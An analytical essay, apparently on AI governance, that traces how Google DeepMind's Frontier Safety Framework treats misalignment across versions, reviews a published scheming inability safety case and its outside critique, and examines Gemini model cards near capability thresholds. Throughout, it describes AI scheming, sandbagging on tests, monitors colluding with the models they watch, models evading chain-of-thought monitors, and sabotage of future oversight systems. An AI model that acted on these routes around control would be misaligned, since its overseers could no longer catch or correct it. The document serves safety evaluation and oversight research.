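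DeepMind wanted developers to use control evaluations to find out whether the safeguards met "the requirements of the safety case", so the safety case would set the standard for the tests. DeepMind had taken this approach to misuse in version 1.0 but abandoned it in version 2.0, a few pages before this passage.

### What DeepMind would do at Level 2

In its table of mitigations, Google DeepMind wrote only that it was "actively researching approaches" to models at Level 2. A reader could infer that a developer should not deploy such a model, if safe deployment requires a safety case and Level 2 means the developer doesn't have one. DeepMind did not state this stricter rule, and came closest in its general remark that a response plan "may involve" a hold, which left the choice open.

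The rest of the wording on deceptive alignment was just as loose. DeepMind wrote that its misuse process "will be applied", but it only expected its approach to deceptive alignment to take "a similar form" in future. It also wrote that "AI developers should" write safety cases, which is advice to the industry. It called the section exploratory and said it described one possible approach.

A firm rule would have placed little burden on DeepMind in early 2025. Two months after version 2.0, its researchers wrote that an inability argument was still appropriate for current models, which would put those models two steps away from Level 2.

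### The April 2025 paper

Those researchers were Shah, Irpan and colleagues, who wrote *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means a system that matches the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. Two of the researchers, Rohin Shah and Lewis Ho, had helped develop version 2.0, and three others, Allan Dafoe, Anca Dragan and Four Flynn, had helped lead that work. The paper is the best guide to what DeepMind's researchers thought a safety case for misalignment could do.

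Shah and colleagues distinguish two ways to argue that a model is unable to do serious damage. A developer can examine one route to harm at a time. For example, if a skilled human can't do serious damage with the model's hacking skills, the model probably can't do it alone. Or the developer can test for abilities that any scheming model would need, such as situational awareness and stealth. The developer then doesn't have to imagine every kind of attack, but models will probably acquire these general abilities before the skills for any particular attack, so this argument will fail sooner. Shah and colleagues warn that inability arguments in general "may stop applying soon". A misaligned model might also deliberately underperform on the tests, so they recommend using several methods to draw out a model's abilities and comparing the results.

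Control, their name for safeguards that work even if the model is hostile, comes next. A control safety case has to cover everything the model produces. Humans can usually recognise unsafe outputs from current systems, so the main difficulty is checking so many of them. Other AI models could do the checking, but a misaligned monitor might collude with the model it is supposed to watch. Shah and colleagues suggested using weaker models that developers have more reason to trust, and said that a control evaluation must include a justification for which models are treated as trusted.

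They expected both arguments to prove insufficient for highly capable systems, which is the situation that DeepMind had called Level 2. They listed four possible replacements and said that all of them needed substantial further research:

- Developers could argue from how a model behaves in realistic situations that tempt it to misbehave. However, reliable ways to measure how misaligned a model is "are currently not available", and bad behaviour might appear only in rare situations that the tests miss.
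- They could argue that training gave the model no incentive to pursue unwanted goals. This might support other arguments but would probably not be enough alone.
- They could examine the model's internal workings, for instance by finding a process that becomes active before the model deceives someone. That would take significant progress in interpretability, the study of how models compute their answers.
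- They could prove mathematically that the model will never do a certain thing, which is currently feasible only for small networks.

Shah and colleagues also noted a drawback of relying on safety cases, which is that some useful precautions are hard to justify in them. For example, training a model to pursue only near-term results may remove its incentive to exploit flaws that an overseer would miss. This training helps most with problems nobody would have noticed, so a safety case has little evidence of its benefit to cite. A company that insisted on safety cases might neglect such measures in favour of ones that are easier to document.

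### Version 3.0: "illustrative only"

In September 2025, Google DeepMind renamed the risk from "deceptive alignment" to "misalignment" and kept both Instrumental Reasoning levels almost word for word. But it deleted the passage on safety cases, including the two arguments, the control evaluations and the rule that a model reaches Level 2 when neither argument applies.

Version 3.0 weakened the remaining language. In version 2.0, DeepMind had said it believed that an automated monitor was "an effective mitigation" at Level 1 and that DeepMind would "use it in high-stakes deployments". In version 3.0, DeepMind called the monitor "one possible mitigation" that "may be applied" in high-stakes *internal* deployments. It called the whole section "illustrative only" and said twice that it attached no explicit risk acceptance criteria to these CCLs. It also left misalignment off the list of risks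 it had identified for assessment, explaining in a note that the topic was still exploratory.

Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) put misalignment in its headline, but most press readers would not have learned that it was the one risk in the document for which DeepMind had set no conditions.

Misalignment still figured in the safety cases that DeepMind required at its AI research CCLs. Staff were to consider, among other factors, how likely misalignment was and whether the model could get round the safeguards. That made some sense, since a misaligned model that builds other models could do a great deal of damage. But speeding up AI research and evading oversight are different abilities. Under version 3.0, a model that could defeat DeepMind's monitoring but had not accelerated AI research would have needed no safety case for misalignment, and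 DeepMind had published no criteria for accepting or refusing it on those grounds.

### Version 3.1: a lower tier with firmer rules

In April 2026, Google DeepMind merged misalignment with AI research in its Frontier Safety Framework. It renamed Level 1 the Stealth and Situational Awareness Tracked Capability Level, kept nearly the same definition, and removed Level 2. The list of changes in version 3.1 includes the merger but not the removal of Level 2.

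For a model at the new TCL, DeepMind "will carry out periodic residual risk assessments" of misalignment. These cover high-risk internal uses as well as external release, and a governance function must find the residual risk acceptable before either can go ahead. If the assessment shows that internal use is too risky without further safeguards, such as monitoring the chain of thought, DeepMind "will" apply them. This was DeepMind's most definite commitment on misalignment so far, but the argument it requires is less demanding than the one version 2.0 described without requiring.

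The main concession in version 3.1 is in the criteria for accepting risk. DeepMind can either show that its safeguards have made the residual risk acceptable or judge that the model is "very unlikely to possess the propensities" (tendencies, as opposed to abilities) needed for a material risk of significant harm. The safety cases in version 2.0 had to work even if the model was trying to undermine control, whereas under version 3.1 DeepMind can accept a model because it probably isn't trying to. This is what Clymer and colleagues called a trustworthiness argument, which they expected developers to need only after arguments from inability and control had stopped working. It also depends on measuring misalignment, which Shah and colleagues had said a year earlier that nobody could do reliably. Methods may have improved since then, but DeepMind did not say in version 3.1 what evidence would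 justify "very unlikely".

The change of tier is also odd, because TCLs are meant for harm that falls short of severe. In 2025, DeepMind treated the old Level 1, at which a model might significantly undermine human control, as a path to severe harm. In 2026, it put the same ability in the lower tier without explaining why. Perhaps it decided that stealth can do only limited damage until a model can also take over AI research, which would fit its decision to keep safety cases for the AI research CCLs. The reviewer in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* called the new TCL's definition "notably vague" and could not tell which evaluations would decide whether a model had reached it, though this was "arguably the most important TCL to get right".

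### Retreat, or honesty about immature science?

In a section that it called exploratory, DeepMind said what developers should do and described an approach to misalignment that it expected to adopt later. It never promised to produce safety cases for misalignment, so this history doesn't show it backing out of a promise as its models improved.

The kinder reading is that DeepMind learned how little anyone knew and stopped overstating what was known. Good evidence supports this. Shah and colleagues called their approach a research agenda and "a roadmap rather than a solution". Two months before version 3.0, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) described monitoring models' written reasoning as imperfect and possibly fragile, and its co-authors included Shah, Dafoe and Dragan. After that, it would have been strange for DeepMind to keep calling such a monitor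 simply "an effective mitigation".

DeepMind continued the work. It analysed a million coding-agent tasks and used the results to build a live monitor for its Gemini Spark agent, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind prepares for rogue AI agents* (2026). The company said that most of the incidents it had flagged came from agents misunderstanding instructions or pursuing a goal too aggressively, and that truly dangerous autonomous agents did not exist yet. In the same article, the Berkeley computer scientist Dawn Song warned about collusion, saying that oversight fails if a monitor protects "its peer". Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a chapter on loss of control, with an assessment against the new TCL and a broader risk assessment that includes a section on key assumptions.

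Immature science explains the softer claims about monitoring and the missing acceptance criteria, but not why DeepMind deleted the two arguments. They required only that a developer say which argument it was relying on and admit when it had none, which doesn't take mature science. Shah and colleagues kept both arguments in their paper and were frank about the weaknesses of each. In May 2025, DeepMind researchers also published a worked inability argument, which is a safety case about misalignment. The company cited that paper as its reference for what a safety case is in version 3.0, the same document from which it had removed safety cases for misalignment. Outside specialists didn't think the subject was too immature for the method either. Feakins and colleagues found significant limitations in existing safety cases for alignment, and in response worked through a new case study on deceptive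 alignment and weapons capabilities.

Shah's own view further complicates the kinder reading. In an interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin, recorded in December 2025, Shah called catastrophic misalignment plausible but unlikely. By Wiblin's summary, he thinks implementing safety work among the competing constraints of a frontier AI company is a bigger challenge than figuring out what work to do. He was not talking about the framework's wording, so this is weak evidence about why the wording changed. But it suggests that someone who helped write the framework did not regard missing science as the main obstacle.

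The law may partly explain why DeepMind marked its experimental plans as illustrative. The reviewer of version 3.1 notes that OpenAI and Anthropic published separate documents to meet their regulatory obligations, while Google appears to use its safety framework for that purpose. Google may have worried that a regulator would try to hold it to the plans, though DeepMind has not said so.

DeepMind's removal of Level 2 is the hardest change to defend as scientific caution. If researchers don't know how to make a model safe once monitoring fails, DeepMind has a reason to name the point of failure and say that releases stop there. Version 2.0 named that point but didn't say that releases would stop there. Under version 3.1, DeepMind's governance function can still refuse a model whose monitor has stopped working, on the general ground that the residual risk is too high, but it can also approve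 that model if staff judge it very unlikely to misbehave.

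## What did DeepMind's published safety case argue, and did it hold up?

In May 2025, Google DeepMind researchers published *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, by Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues. It contains a worked safety case, an inability argument that outsiders could check step by step. DeepMind still cites it in version 3.1 of its framework as the reference for safety cases, so it is a good guide to what the company means by the term.

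The safety case addressed scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. Phuong and colleagues argued that models at the time lacked the skill to cause severe harm this way, whatever their goals.

### The argument in seven steps

DeepMind researchers summarised the argument in a post, *Evaluating and monitoring for AI scheming*, and the company set out the threat behind it again in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). Together they give this chain:

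1. A scheming model could do severe harm by three main routes: sabotaging code, sabotaging research, or steering people into bad decisions.
2. Companies will oversee their models about as well as they oversee their staff, for instance through code review and security monitoring. Oversight of this kind usually prevents people from doing substantial damage.
3. To get past it, a model would need the stealth of a top human.
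4. The model would also need at least basic situational awareness, because it has to choose a strategy that suits the setting in which it is running.
5. Five tests stand for stealth and eleven for situational awareness. A model that fails most of them lacks the abilities.
6. Current models fail most of them.
7. Current models therefore cannot cause severe harm by scheming, even if they are misaligned.

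It is reassuring if a model fails the tests, because it would need both abilities to do the damage, so the conclusion holds if it lacks either one. Once a model has both, the argument no longer works, and DeepMind would have to rely on its monitoring argument.

### The tests and the scores

In each stealth test, the model has an ordinary job and a secret harmful one, which it must finish without anyone noticing. In one, it plays a personal assistant with secret instructions to make the user miss an important meeting and hide its part in this. The models almost never completed two of the four steps required, while the people who took the same test always completed the first three and often all four.

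In most of the situational awareness tests, some part of the model's own setup, such as a limit on how much text it can produce, gets in the way of its task. The testers check whether the model notices the obstacle and deals with it without being told to.

The researchers tested models including Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. According to *Evaluating and monitoring for AI scheming*, the most capable models passed 2 of the 5 stealth tests and 2 of the 11 situational awareness tests. Three of those 11 were passed by at least one model, another 2 were solved only rarely, and the other 6 were never solved.

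A model passes a stealth test if it "performs better than the top 50% of human baselines". The phrase could mean either that the model must outperform the stronger half of the human participants or only that it must rank among them. A commenter on the post asked whether passing even one stealth test should have invalidated the safety case. That standard seems too strict, since some of the models' successes came in simple one-step scenarios. But "most of the tests" is a loose standard for a conclusion as strong as step 7.

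Phuong and colleagues acknowledged such weaknesses. They called some of their thresholds "somewhat arbitrary" and said readers should take the human scores "with a pinch of salt", as Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) report in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Few people had taken the tests, and their scores were noisy. The tests might be too hard or too specific to show what a model could do elsewhere. Models might also have scored low because they were sandbagging or because the testers had given them inadequate software tools.

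The researchers had doubts about step 2 as well. Models work faster than people and may have more opportunities to do harm. A model with superhuman coding skill might write code its reviewers can't follow. Companies might also oversee models less closely than they oversee staff, to save money. Phuong and colleagues still concluded that the case would hold for the near future, and limited it to the models' "immediate successors" within four months.

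### An outside team tries to break it

Barrett and colleagues examined the case for the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce. Six people each spent about a day a week on it for three months. Their paper has seven authors, including Robin Bloomfield of City St George's, University of London, who co-developed the method they used, and Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, who had helped Stelling score twelve companies' frameworks. Some of the team had not worked on a safety case before.

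The method, Assurance 2.0, requires that no credible doubt remain that could change the conclusion. Each reviewer first read the case alone and wrote down concerns, so that the group wouldn't settle too early on one view. The team then checked the logic, made its own list of ways a model could cause harm, weighed the test results, and wrote three "counter-cases", which are structured arguments that the safety case does not justify its conclusion.

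The reviewers praised the researchers for releasing the tests and called the argument "unusually explicit" compared with most public justifications for deploying frontier models. They also found serious problems, starting with a main claim that was broader than the argument for it. In the paper's diagram, the claim is that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", but the argument in the text covers only scheming. The reviewers understood that DeepMind had worded the claim broadly on purpose because it assumed oversight would prevent severe harm whatever its cause.

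The broad wording is hard to defend. An engineer might give a coding agent too many permissions and approve a faulty change that takes down a cloud service used by hospitals and airlines. The agent could cause that outage without stealth or situational awareness. A claim limited to scheming would have avoided this objection.

Two terms in the claim were also undefined. Phuong and colleagues did not say what counted as severe harm, so the reviewers chose their own threshold of losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. It was also unclear whether "internal deployment" meant use within Google DeepMind or across Google, whose roughly 185,000 employees run products such as Search, Android and Google Cloud. This matters because a model with access to more important systems can do more damage with the same skills.

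### Does severe harm really take exceptional stealth?

The argument depends heavily on step 2, the claim that ordinary oversight stops people from doing severe harm. The paper's diagram lists "threat modelling and examples" as the evidence for this, but Barrett and colleagues found only a short paragraph appealing to companies' experience with human employees.

The reviewers offered two counterexamples. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows machines and caused losses that the reviewers put at $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty software that sent more than four million orders into the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. In both cases, a faulty change reached live systems through a privileged route, and ordinary controls failed to stop it.

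Both examples were accidents, so they don't show that a saboteur could do the same and escape notice. Knight Capital's loss was also less than half the reviewers' threshold for severe harm. Still, CrowdStrike refutes the literal claim that people under normal oversight cannot cause severe harm. It also suggests that the stealth a model needs may depend on how quickly the damage happens, because a model that can do the damage within an hour through one approved change doesn't need to deceive its overseers for months.

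The reviewers also disputed that a model needs both stealth and situational awareness. A company may include the relevant facts about a model's setting in its instructions, so the model wouldn't have to work them out. A model with situational awareness but little stealth might persuade employees to relax their oversight. If either ability can be enough, a safety case has to show that the model lacks both, and the reviewers recommended rewriting the argument to do so. The new version would be harder to defend, because it could fail if the model passed the tests for either ability.

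Phuong and colleagues claimed that experts agree severe harm requires "basic" situational awareness, and they cited two works. The reviewers found that these works support a weaker claim. One describes how a model might deceive its trainers but doesn't specify how much awareness that takes. The other also discusses alignment failures that involve no situational awareness.

Another problem is that the case is supposed to be about inability but is partly a control argument. The team noted this at the start but did not develop it. The amount of stealth a model needs to cause severe harm depends on how well people oversee it. If a company halves the time its engineers spend on code review, a model that was too clumsy to cause such harm may become able to, even though the model is the same. A control argument therefore needs evidence that the controls work. Phuong and colleagues tested the models'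 stealth in artificial tasks, but they presented no tests of the oversight at Google on which step 2 relies.

The reviewers added a longer-term version of this worry. DeepMind uses its models to help write software, which may include the systems that test and monitor later models. A misaligned model could weaken those systems through its routine work, and a more capable successor could exploit the weaknesses. The reviewers rated the plausibility of this as low to moderate, but rising. They thought it highly plausible that, without strong oversight, staff would gradually hand over so much work to models that they no longer understood their own systems, even if every model were well aligned.

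### What the scores can support

Barrett and colleagues counted only about three distinct tests among the eleven for situational awareness, because in nine of them the model has to realise that it can't complete its task without changing a configuration file. They also thought that only two of the five stealth tests meaningfully supported DeepMind's claim.

Two other tests counted weakly against it. In one, models tried to influence a person's hiring decision and succeeded undetected 35–56% of the time. A bad hire is much less serious than a catastrophe, and the reviewers thought this test measured persuasion more than stealth. But the models' success is still concerning because steering people into bad decisions is one of the three routes to severe harm in step 1.

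The team judged how strong its evidence was by asking whether a model that lacked an ability would be more likely to score low than one that had it. It published no numbers because any estimate would have been highly subjective, but invented ones can illustrate the reasoning. Suppose a model fails the tests 95% of the time if it lacks the skills they measure and 20% of the time if it has them. Someone who was 50% confident that the model lacked the skills should be 83% confident after seeing it fail.

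The tests give less support to the broader claim that the model lacks the stealth it would need in deployment. A model with that stealth might still fail the tests 60% of the time, because they leave out the memory, tools and background information it would have in deployment. In that case, the same failure raises confidence in the broader claim from 50% to only 61%. The reviewers likewise found, for both abilities, moderate support for the claim that the model lacked the skills the tests measured, and weak support for the claim that it lacked the abilities that matter in deployment.

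The reviewers' most demanding objection would defeat any safety case that relied on tests alone. They wrote that for systems that could cause severe harm, safety engineers typically have to show that the probability of failure is around one in a billion. Ruling out a higher rate with 95% confidence would take about three billion trials without a failure, and no developer could run that many tests of this kind. The standard is also a poor fit for an inability argument, which aims to show that a model can't do something, however often it tries. But the reviewers were right that other industries don't rely on product tests alone. Those industries also look at how a company controls changes to its product, trains its safety staff and resists commercial pressure. DeepMind's case didn't address any of these.

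None of this shows that Gemini 2.5 Pro was dangerous. The reviewers tried to show that the model was not safe to deploy, but they did not claim that deploying it would cause severe harm. The model may well have been too weak to scheme effectively. The reviewers concluded that the argument had important gaps as the basis for a high-stakes deployment, and said that these gaps reflected the state of the field and were not unique to DeepMind.

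### Did DeepMind rely on it?

Whether that standard was fair depends on what the safety case was for. Barrett and colleagues could not tell whether DeepMind had used it in deciding to deploy Gemini 2.5 or had meant it only as exploratory research. The Gemini 2.5 Pro model card cites the paper and reports that an experimental version of the model had not reached an alert threshold, which suggests the safety case played some role in the decision. But DeepMind later called its misalignment levels illustrative in version 3.0 of its framework. The reviewers listed fourteen possible reasons for publishing the case, from supporting a deployment decision to heading off regulation.

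If the safety case was research, some of the criticism is too harsh, because nobody expects a research paper to include a register of hazards or a list of which employees will use the model. Those omissions are serious if DeepMind used it to justify a deployment. The company could have said in one sentence which it was. One of its researchers, Mary Phuong, clarified the main claim before the review began, and DeepMind had the chance to comment on a draft, but the reviewers report no response from the company to their findings.

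DeepMind used the inability argument more clearly six months after publishing it, to explain why a worrying test result did not matter much. Outside testers had found that Gemini 3 Pro had a "substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances". DeepMind acknowledged that this might affect users in rare cases, but judged it very unlikely to cause severe harm because the model was not good enough at stealth and situational awareness.

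That is a reasonable use of such an argument, but DeepMind attached no explicit risk acceptance criteria to these tests. It counted low scores in the model's favour without having said what it would do about high ones, so the case could support a release but stated no result that would prevent one.

### Looking for evidence that agrees with you

Confirmation bias leads people writing a safety case to notice mainly the evidence that supports what they already believe. The standard example is the Nimrod aircraft lost over Afghanistan. Charles Haddon-Cave's inquiry found that the people who prepared its safety case widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. They did not use the safety case to look for ways the aircraft might kill its crew.

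Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, recommends starting from the assumption that the system is unsafe and trying to show that it is. Barrett and colleagues took this approach and called it a powerful way to counter confirmation bias. Other remedies are to record every known reason the argument might fail, commission an opposing case like the one Clymer and colleagues proposed, and use several kinds of evidence so that one mistaken assumption doesn't affect all of it.

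Phuong and colleagues did well at finding problems in their own argument. The reviewers list 20 logical problems, or defeaters, and credit the DeepMind researchers with having already noted 10 of them. People blinded by confirmation bias would not have found so many. But the researchers had not noted the objection that one of the two abilities might be enough, even though the structure of their argument depends on a model needing both.

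The researchers were also less careful in handling the problems they found. They described the defeaters as important but judged that the case would hold anyway, without estimating how much risk each one left or explaining why that risk was acceptable. By the reviewers' standard, nobody can accept the residual risk while defeaters remain unanswered. That standard is very strict for a field in which some doubts will remain for years, but the researchers could at least have said which doubts worried them most and what result would have changed their minds.

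The case relied almost entirely on evidence of how the models behaved in tests. If a model deliberately underperformed, or sandbagged, every result could be misleading at once. The reviewers found that the researchers had acknowledged this possibility but taken no steps to rule it out. DeepMind later partly addressed this problem. For Gemini 3 Pro, it ran automated checks for sandbagging and had staff read transcripts. They found several in which the model recognised that it was in an artificial environment, but none in which it deliberately did badly. This is useful evidence, though a model that was good at stealth might also hide its sandbagging.

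The opposing case came from outside the company, eleven months after the original. For future cases, the reviewers recommend a back-and-forth in which they could reject an argument early and ask for what is missing. They also suggest that the company, not named employees, should be the author of any safety case that supports a deployment. This would make clear who was responsible, and reviewers might find it easier to criticise the work if they weren't criticising individuals.

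An adversarial review has its own bias, since people looking for faults usually find some. The list of 20 defeaters mixes objections that could overturn the conclusion with narrower ones, such as the complaint that a pass mark was set arbitrarily. A decision-maker would need to know which ones could change the decision. The reviewers' doubts about oversight and about the tests' relevance to real use could, and DeepMind's own researchers had raised versions of both.

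### How long can an inability argument last?

Phuong and colleagues gave their case a life of four months. The review took three, so even a team that had started on publication day would have finished shortly before the case expired. DeepMind did repeat the tests on later models:

| Model | Situational awareness tests | Stealth tests |
|---|---|---|
| Most capable models, May 2025 | 2 of 11 | 2 of 5 |
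| Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 3 of 11 | 1 of 4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, February 2026 | Almost 100% success on three tests, inconsistent on others | Similar to Gemini 3 Pro |

The first two rows suggest little change. Google DeepMind tested an earlier version of Gemini 3 Pro and judged the final version not materially more capable. It used four stealth tests, although the report mentions five elsewhere.

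Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reported that the model, using its Deep Think mode, almost always solved three situational awareness tests that no earlier model had solved consistently. DeepMind concluded that the model was still below the alert threshold because its performance on other tests was uneven. The blog post *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* complained that DeepMind had published only a quick summary of these results.

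The uneven results may be less reassuring than DeepMind suggested. All three tests belong to the group of nine that Barrett and colleagues found to be variations on one pattern. A model that reliably notices and removes a limit in three of them probably has the ability that all nine were meant to detect. Its failures on the rest could come from other weaknesses, such as giving up too early or using tools badly. If so, counting passes understates the model's ability to notice and remove limits.

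The speed of the change is also a concern because Google DeepMind relies on its alert thresholds as a "safety buffer", which works only if no model can jump from below the threshold to the CCL between two regular rounds of tests. In the three months between the reports on Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepMind's results on these three tests went from unreliable to nearly perfect. Part of the gain may have come from Deep Think mode, so the two models' results aren't strictly comparable, but a buffer still has to allow for jumps this sudden.

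DeepMind's original conclusion could stand without the situational awareness half of the argument, because a model that lacks stealth still lacks one of the two required abilities. But the whole case would then depend on four or five stealth tests, and the reviewers considered only two of them informative.

AI developers are also working to improve the same abilities that an inability argument depends on models lacking. Customers want agents that understand the setting they work in, plan ahead and grasp what other people know, and Barrett and colleagues point out that these abilities also help a model scheme. Developers therefore can't treat such progress as an unlikely threat to the case. The reviewers wanted the case to specify in advance what behaviour would invalidate it, which the four-month limit does not do. The limit is easy to check, but a model could become dangerous before it expires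 or remain harmless long after.

DeepMind's researchers expected the argument from inability to stop working eventually. In *Evaluating and monitoring for AI scheming*, they called inability an "early-game strategy" and chain-of-thought monitoring a possible "mid-game strategy". In a companion study, they trained or instructed models to evade such monitors, and the models succeeded only with significant help. They also expected monitoring to become less reliable as models learned to do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

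*All Science Papers*, from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for scheming, describes two other inability arguments to try in between: that a model can't scheme without leaving readable traces, and that it can't cause harm even while scheming. Apollo writes that once a model can scheme without readable traces, developers would need to monitor its internal workings, and that no existing technique for doing this is reliable enough to support a safety case.

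Version 3.1 of DeepMind's framework now also allows a developer to argue that a model is unlikely to scheme even if it can. The evidence for this is mixed. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* used a new automated tool, Gram, and found misbehaviour in about 2–3% of simulated scenarios, and in up to 8% when a more aggressive automated tester created them. Gemini 3 models also produced notably more scheming-related reasoning than Gemini 2.5 models. These rates come from artificial situations and can't be applied to ordinary use, but they are high enough that DeepMind would have to explain how they fit with a finding that its models were "very unlikely" to have dangerous tendencies. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) examined the model's tendencies as well as its abilities, with a separate alignment assessment that covers cheating and overreach.

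## What did DeepMind publish when Gemini models neared its thresholds?

Between March 2025 and February 2026, Google DeepMind released at least four Gemini models that reached an alert threshold, its warning that a critical capability level (CCL) may be close. Each time it concluded that the model had not reached the CCL, though it could not rule that out at first for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. DeepMind gave the results for the first three models in its November 2025 report on Gemini 3 Pro, and for the fourth in the model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

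| Release | Domain nearest a CCL | Test result | DeepMind's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | Cyberattacks | 6 of 12 hard challenges | Alert threshold reached, CCL not reached |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, August 2025 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | No score in the November 2025 account | CCL not ruled out at first, later judged not reached |
| Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | Cyberattacks | 11 of 12 hard challenges, 0 of 13 harder ones | Alert threshold reached, CCL not reached |
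| Gemini 3.1 Pro, February 2026 | Cyberattacks | Stronger than Gemini 3 Pro | Alert threshold reached, CCL not reached |

In the Gemini 3 Pro report, Google DeepMind said it would "continue to deploy mitigations" against both cyberattacks and weapons. It judged that the cyber mitigations "substantially reduce the risk posed", but the report's cybersecurity chapter doesn't identify them or include any test of how well they work.

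There is no public sign that DeepMind's governance body approved a safety case for any of these models, or that the company delayed, restricted or refused a release because of one. The safety case it did publish, on scheming, may have been only exploratory research. DeepMind probably wouldn't publish a model card for a model it refused to release, so these documents can't show how often it has refused.

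### The late model card

Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a model card. On 9 April, Fortune (2025) described this as an apparent violation of Google's promises to the US government and international bodies. At the Seoul summit, Google had pledged to "provide public transparency on the implementation" of its safety evaluations. Companies could withhold details from the public if releasing them would increase risk or reveal too much commercial information, but they were still supposed to share those details with their home governments. The pledge set no deadline for publishing information about a particular model, so Google's critics had a stronger case that it had violated the pledge's purpose than that it had violated the wording.

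The card that followed was six pages long. Kevin Bankston, an AI governance expert, called it "meager", according to Fortune. Google called the charge "inaccurate" and said it would publish a fuller report "once per model family". This plan also worried Bankston, because Google might stop publishing separate results for versions fine-tuned for uses such as coding or cybersecurity, which can behave very differently from the original model.

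His concern was reasonable. Deep Think, a variant, came closer to a CCL than any other 2.5 model, and anyone who relied on the results for 2.5 Pro would have missed the warning about weapons. Google DeepMind did publish a separate card for the variant, the *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), on 1 August.

The name "Gemini 2.5 Pro" covered more than one model. In a footnote to the May 2025 revision of its model card, *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview*, Google DeepMind said that it would now call the model it had been calling "Preview" "Experimental (03-25)", to distinguish it from a newer version. This may explain why the card reported that an experimental version had not reached an alert threshold, while DeepMind later wrote that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks. A safety case has to identify the system it covers, and readers of these early cards could easily have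 mistaken which model was meant.

In August, British lawmakers accused Google of "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public", as Fortune (2025) reported. They complained that the card lacked "any substantive detail about external evaluations" and that Google had refused to confirm whether government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute had tested the model. DeepMind replied that it was meeting its commitments and that the institute and other outside testers had checked Gemini 2.5, but it did not name the other testers or say what the institute had found.

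DeepMind published much more about Gemini 3 Pro. In its *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025), Google DeepMind promised more information than in earlier cards about training data, distribution and intended uses. The separate framework report included outside testers' findings in every domain, though DeepMind did not name the testers. Fuller reports did not become routine straight away. In July 2026, Google DeepMind still told website visitors they could see "the full results" in its safety reports, but the page listed only the Gemini 3 Pro report.

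### Deep Think and the benefit of the doubt

In the Gemini 3 Pro report, Google DeepMind says that if it can't rule out that a model has reached a critical capability level (CCL), it labels the model "cannot rule out being at the CCL" and will "mitigate accordingly". This is a good rule because it treats uncertainty as a reason to mitigate. It applied to Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, which may have been able to give serious help to someone developing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.

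Of the four releases, a safety case would have mattered most for Deep Think. Version 2.0 of the framework, in force at the time, required an approved safety case before general release for each CCL a model had "reached". DeepMind did not make clear whether a CCL it couldn't rule out counted as reached. If so, Deep Think should have had a safety case before any general release. If not, DeepMind could have released the model with extra safeguards but no approved argument that they were sufficient.

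DeepMind later wrote that "subsequent analysis confirmed that the CCL was not met", but the Gemini 3 Pro report does not include the analysis. By then, DeepMind had also revised its framework to assess the extra harm a model might cause in the real world rather than capability alone. The conclusion may have changed because of new evidence about Deep Think or because DeepMind applied a new standard to the old evidence.

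The revision affected the next model's result. Deep Think had reached the alert threshold for weapons, but Gemini 3 Pro did not, although it scored higher on some of the relevant biology tests, with a notable gain on one about planning DNA cloning. DeepMind found no significant change on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments. It attributed the different threshold result to the updated framework, which it called "more appropriately calibrated to real world harm".

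There was evidence for that view. Outside testers found that Gemini 3 Pro might save time for people with technical training but was of little use, and sometimes a hindrance, to people with less. A model can improve at exam questions without becoming much more useful to an amateur in a laboratory. Still, DeepMind could have reported how Deep Think would have done under the new standard and Gemini 3 Pro under the old one, so that readers could separate the change in the models from the change in the standard.

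### Gemini 3 Pro and the five tests

Deep Think came closer to a CCL, but DeepMind published a far more detailed argument about Gemini 3 Pro and cyberattacks, so that release offers more material for the five tests.

DeepMind claimed that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the cyber CCL, the level at which it would provide enough help with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". DeepMind had built two sets of challenges with an outside company. The older set tests single difficult tasks, such as writing an exploit for a known vulnerability, and Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hardest. In the newer set, the model has to carry out a whole attack, for example by scouting a network, breaking in, mapping what is inside and breaking in again. It solved none of those 13. DeepMind treated this result as confirmation that the model was below the CCL, but didn't say what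 score would have put it above.

DeepMind explained the reasoning behind its tests unusually well. Staff studied more than ten of the most damaging cyberattacks of the previous 15 years and divided each into seven phases, from reconnaissance to the attacker's final objective. For each attack, one or two specialists estimated the cost of every phase and how much of it AI might automate. DeepMind then identified four skills the attacks required and built challenges to test them. This explanation is much closer to a safety case than a bare score of 11 out of 12, because a reader can see why the challenges are relevant.

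The last step of DeepMind's argument is weak. DeepMind said it aimed to estimate how much the model would reduce an attacker's costs, and a model can reduce them a great deal without completing an attack alone. Suppose an attack has five stages that cost the same, and a model reliably completes four but never the fifth. It would score zero on the new challenges while saving a human attacker 80% of the cost. The older set of challenges is better at detecting that kind of help, and Gemini 3 Pro almost passed it. DeepMind needed to argue that help with separate stages would not add severe harm, but it based its conclusion on the zero score alone.

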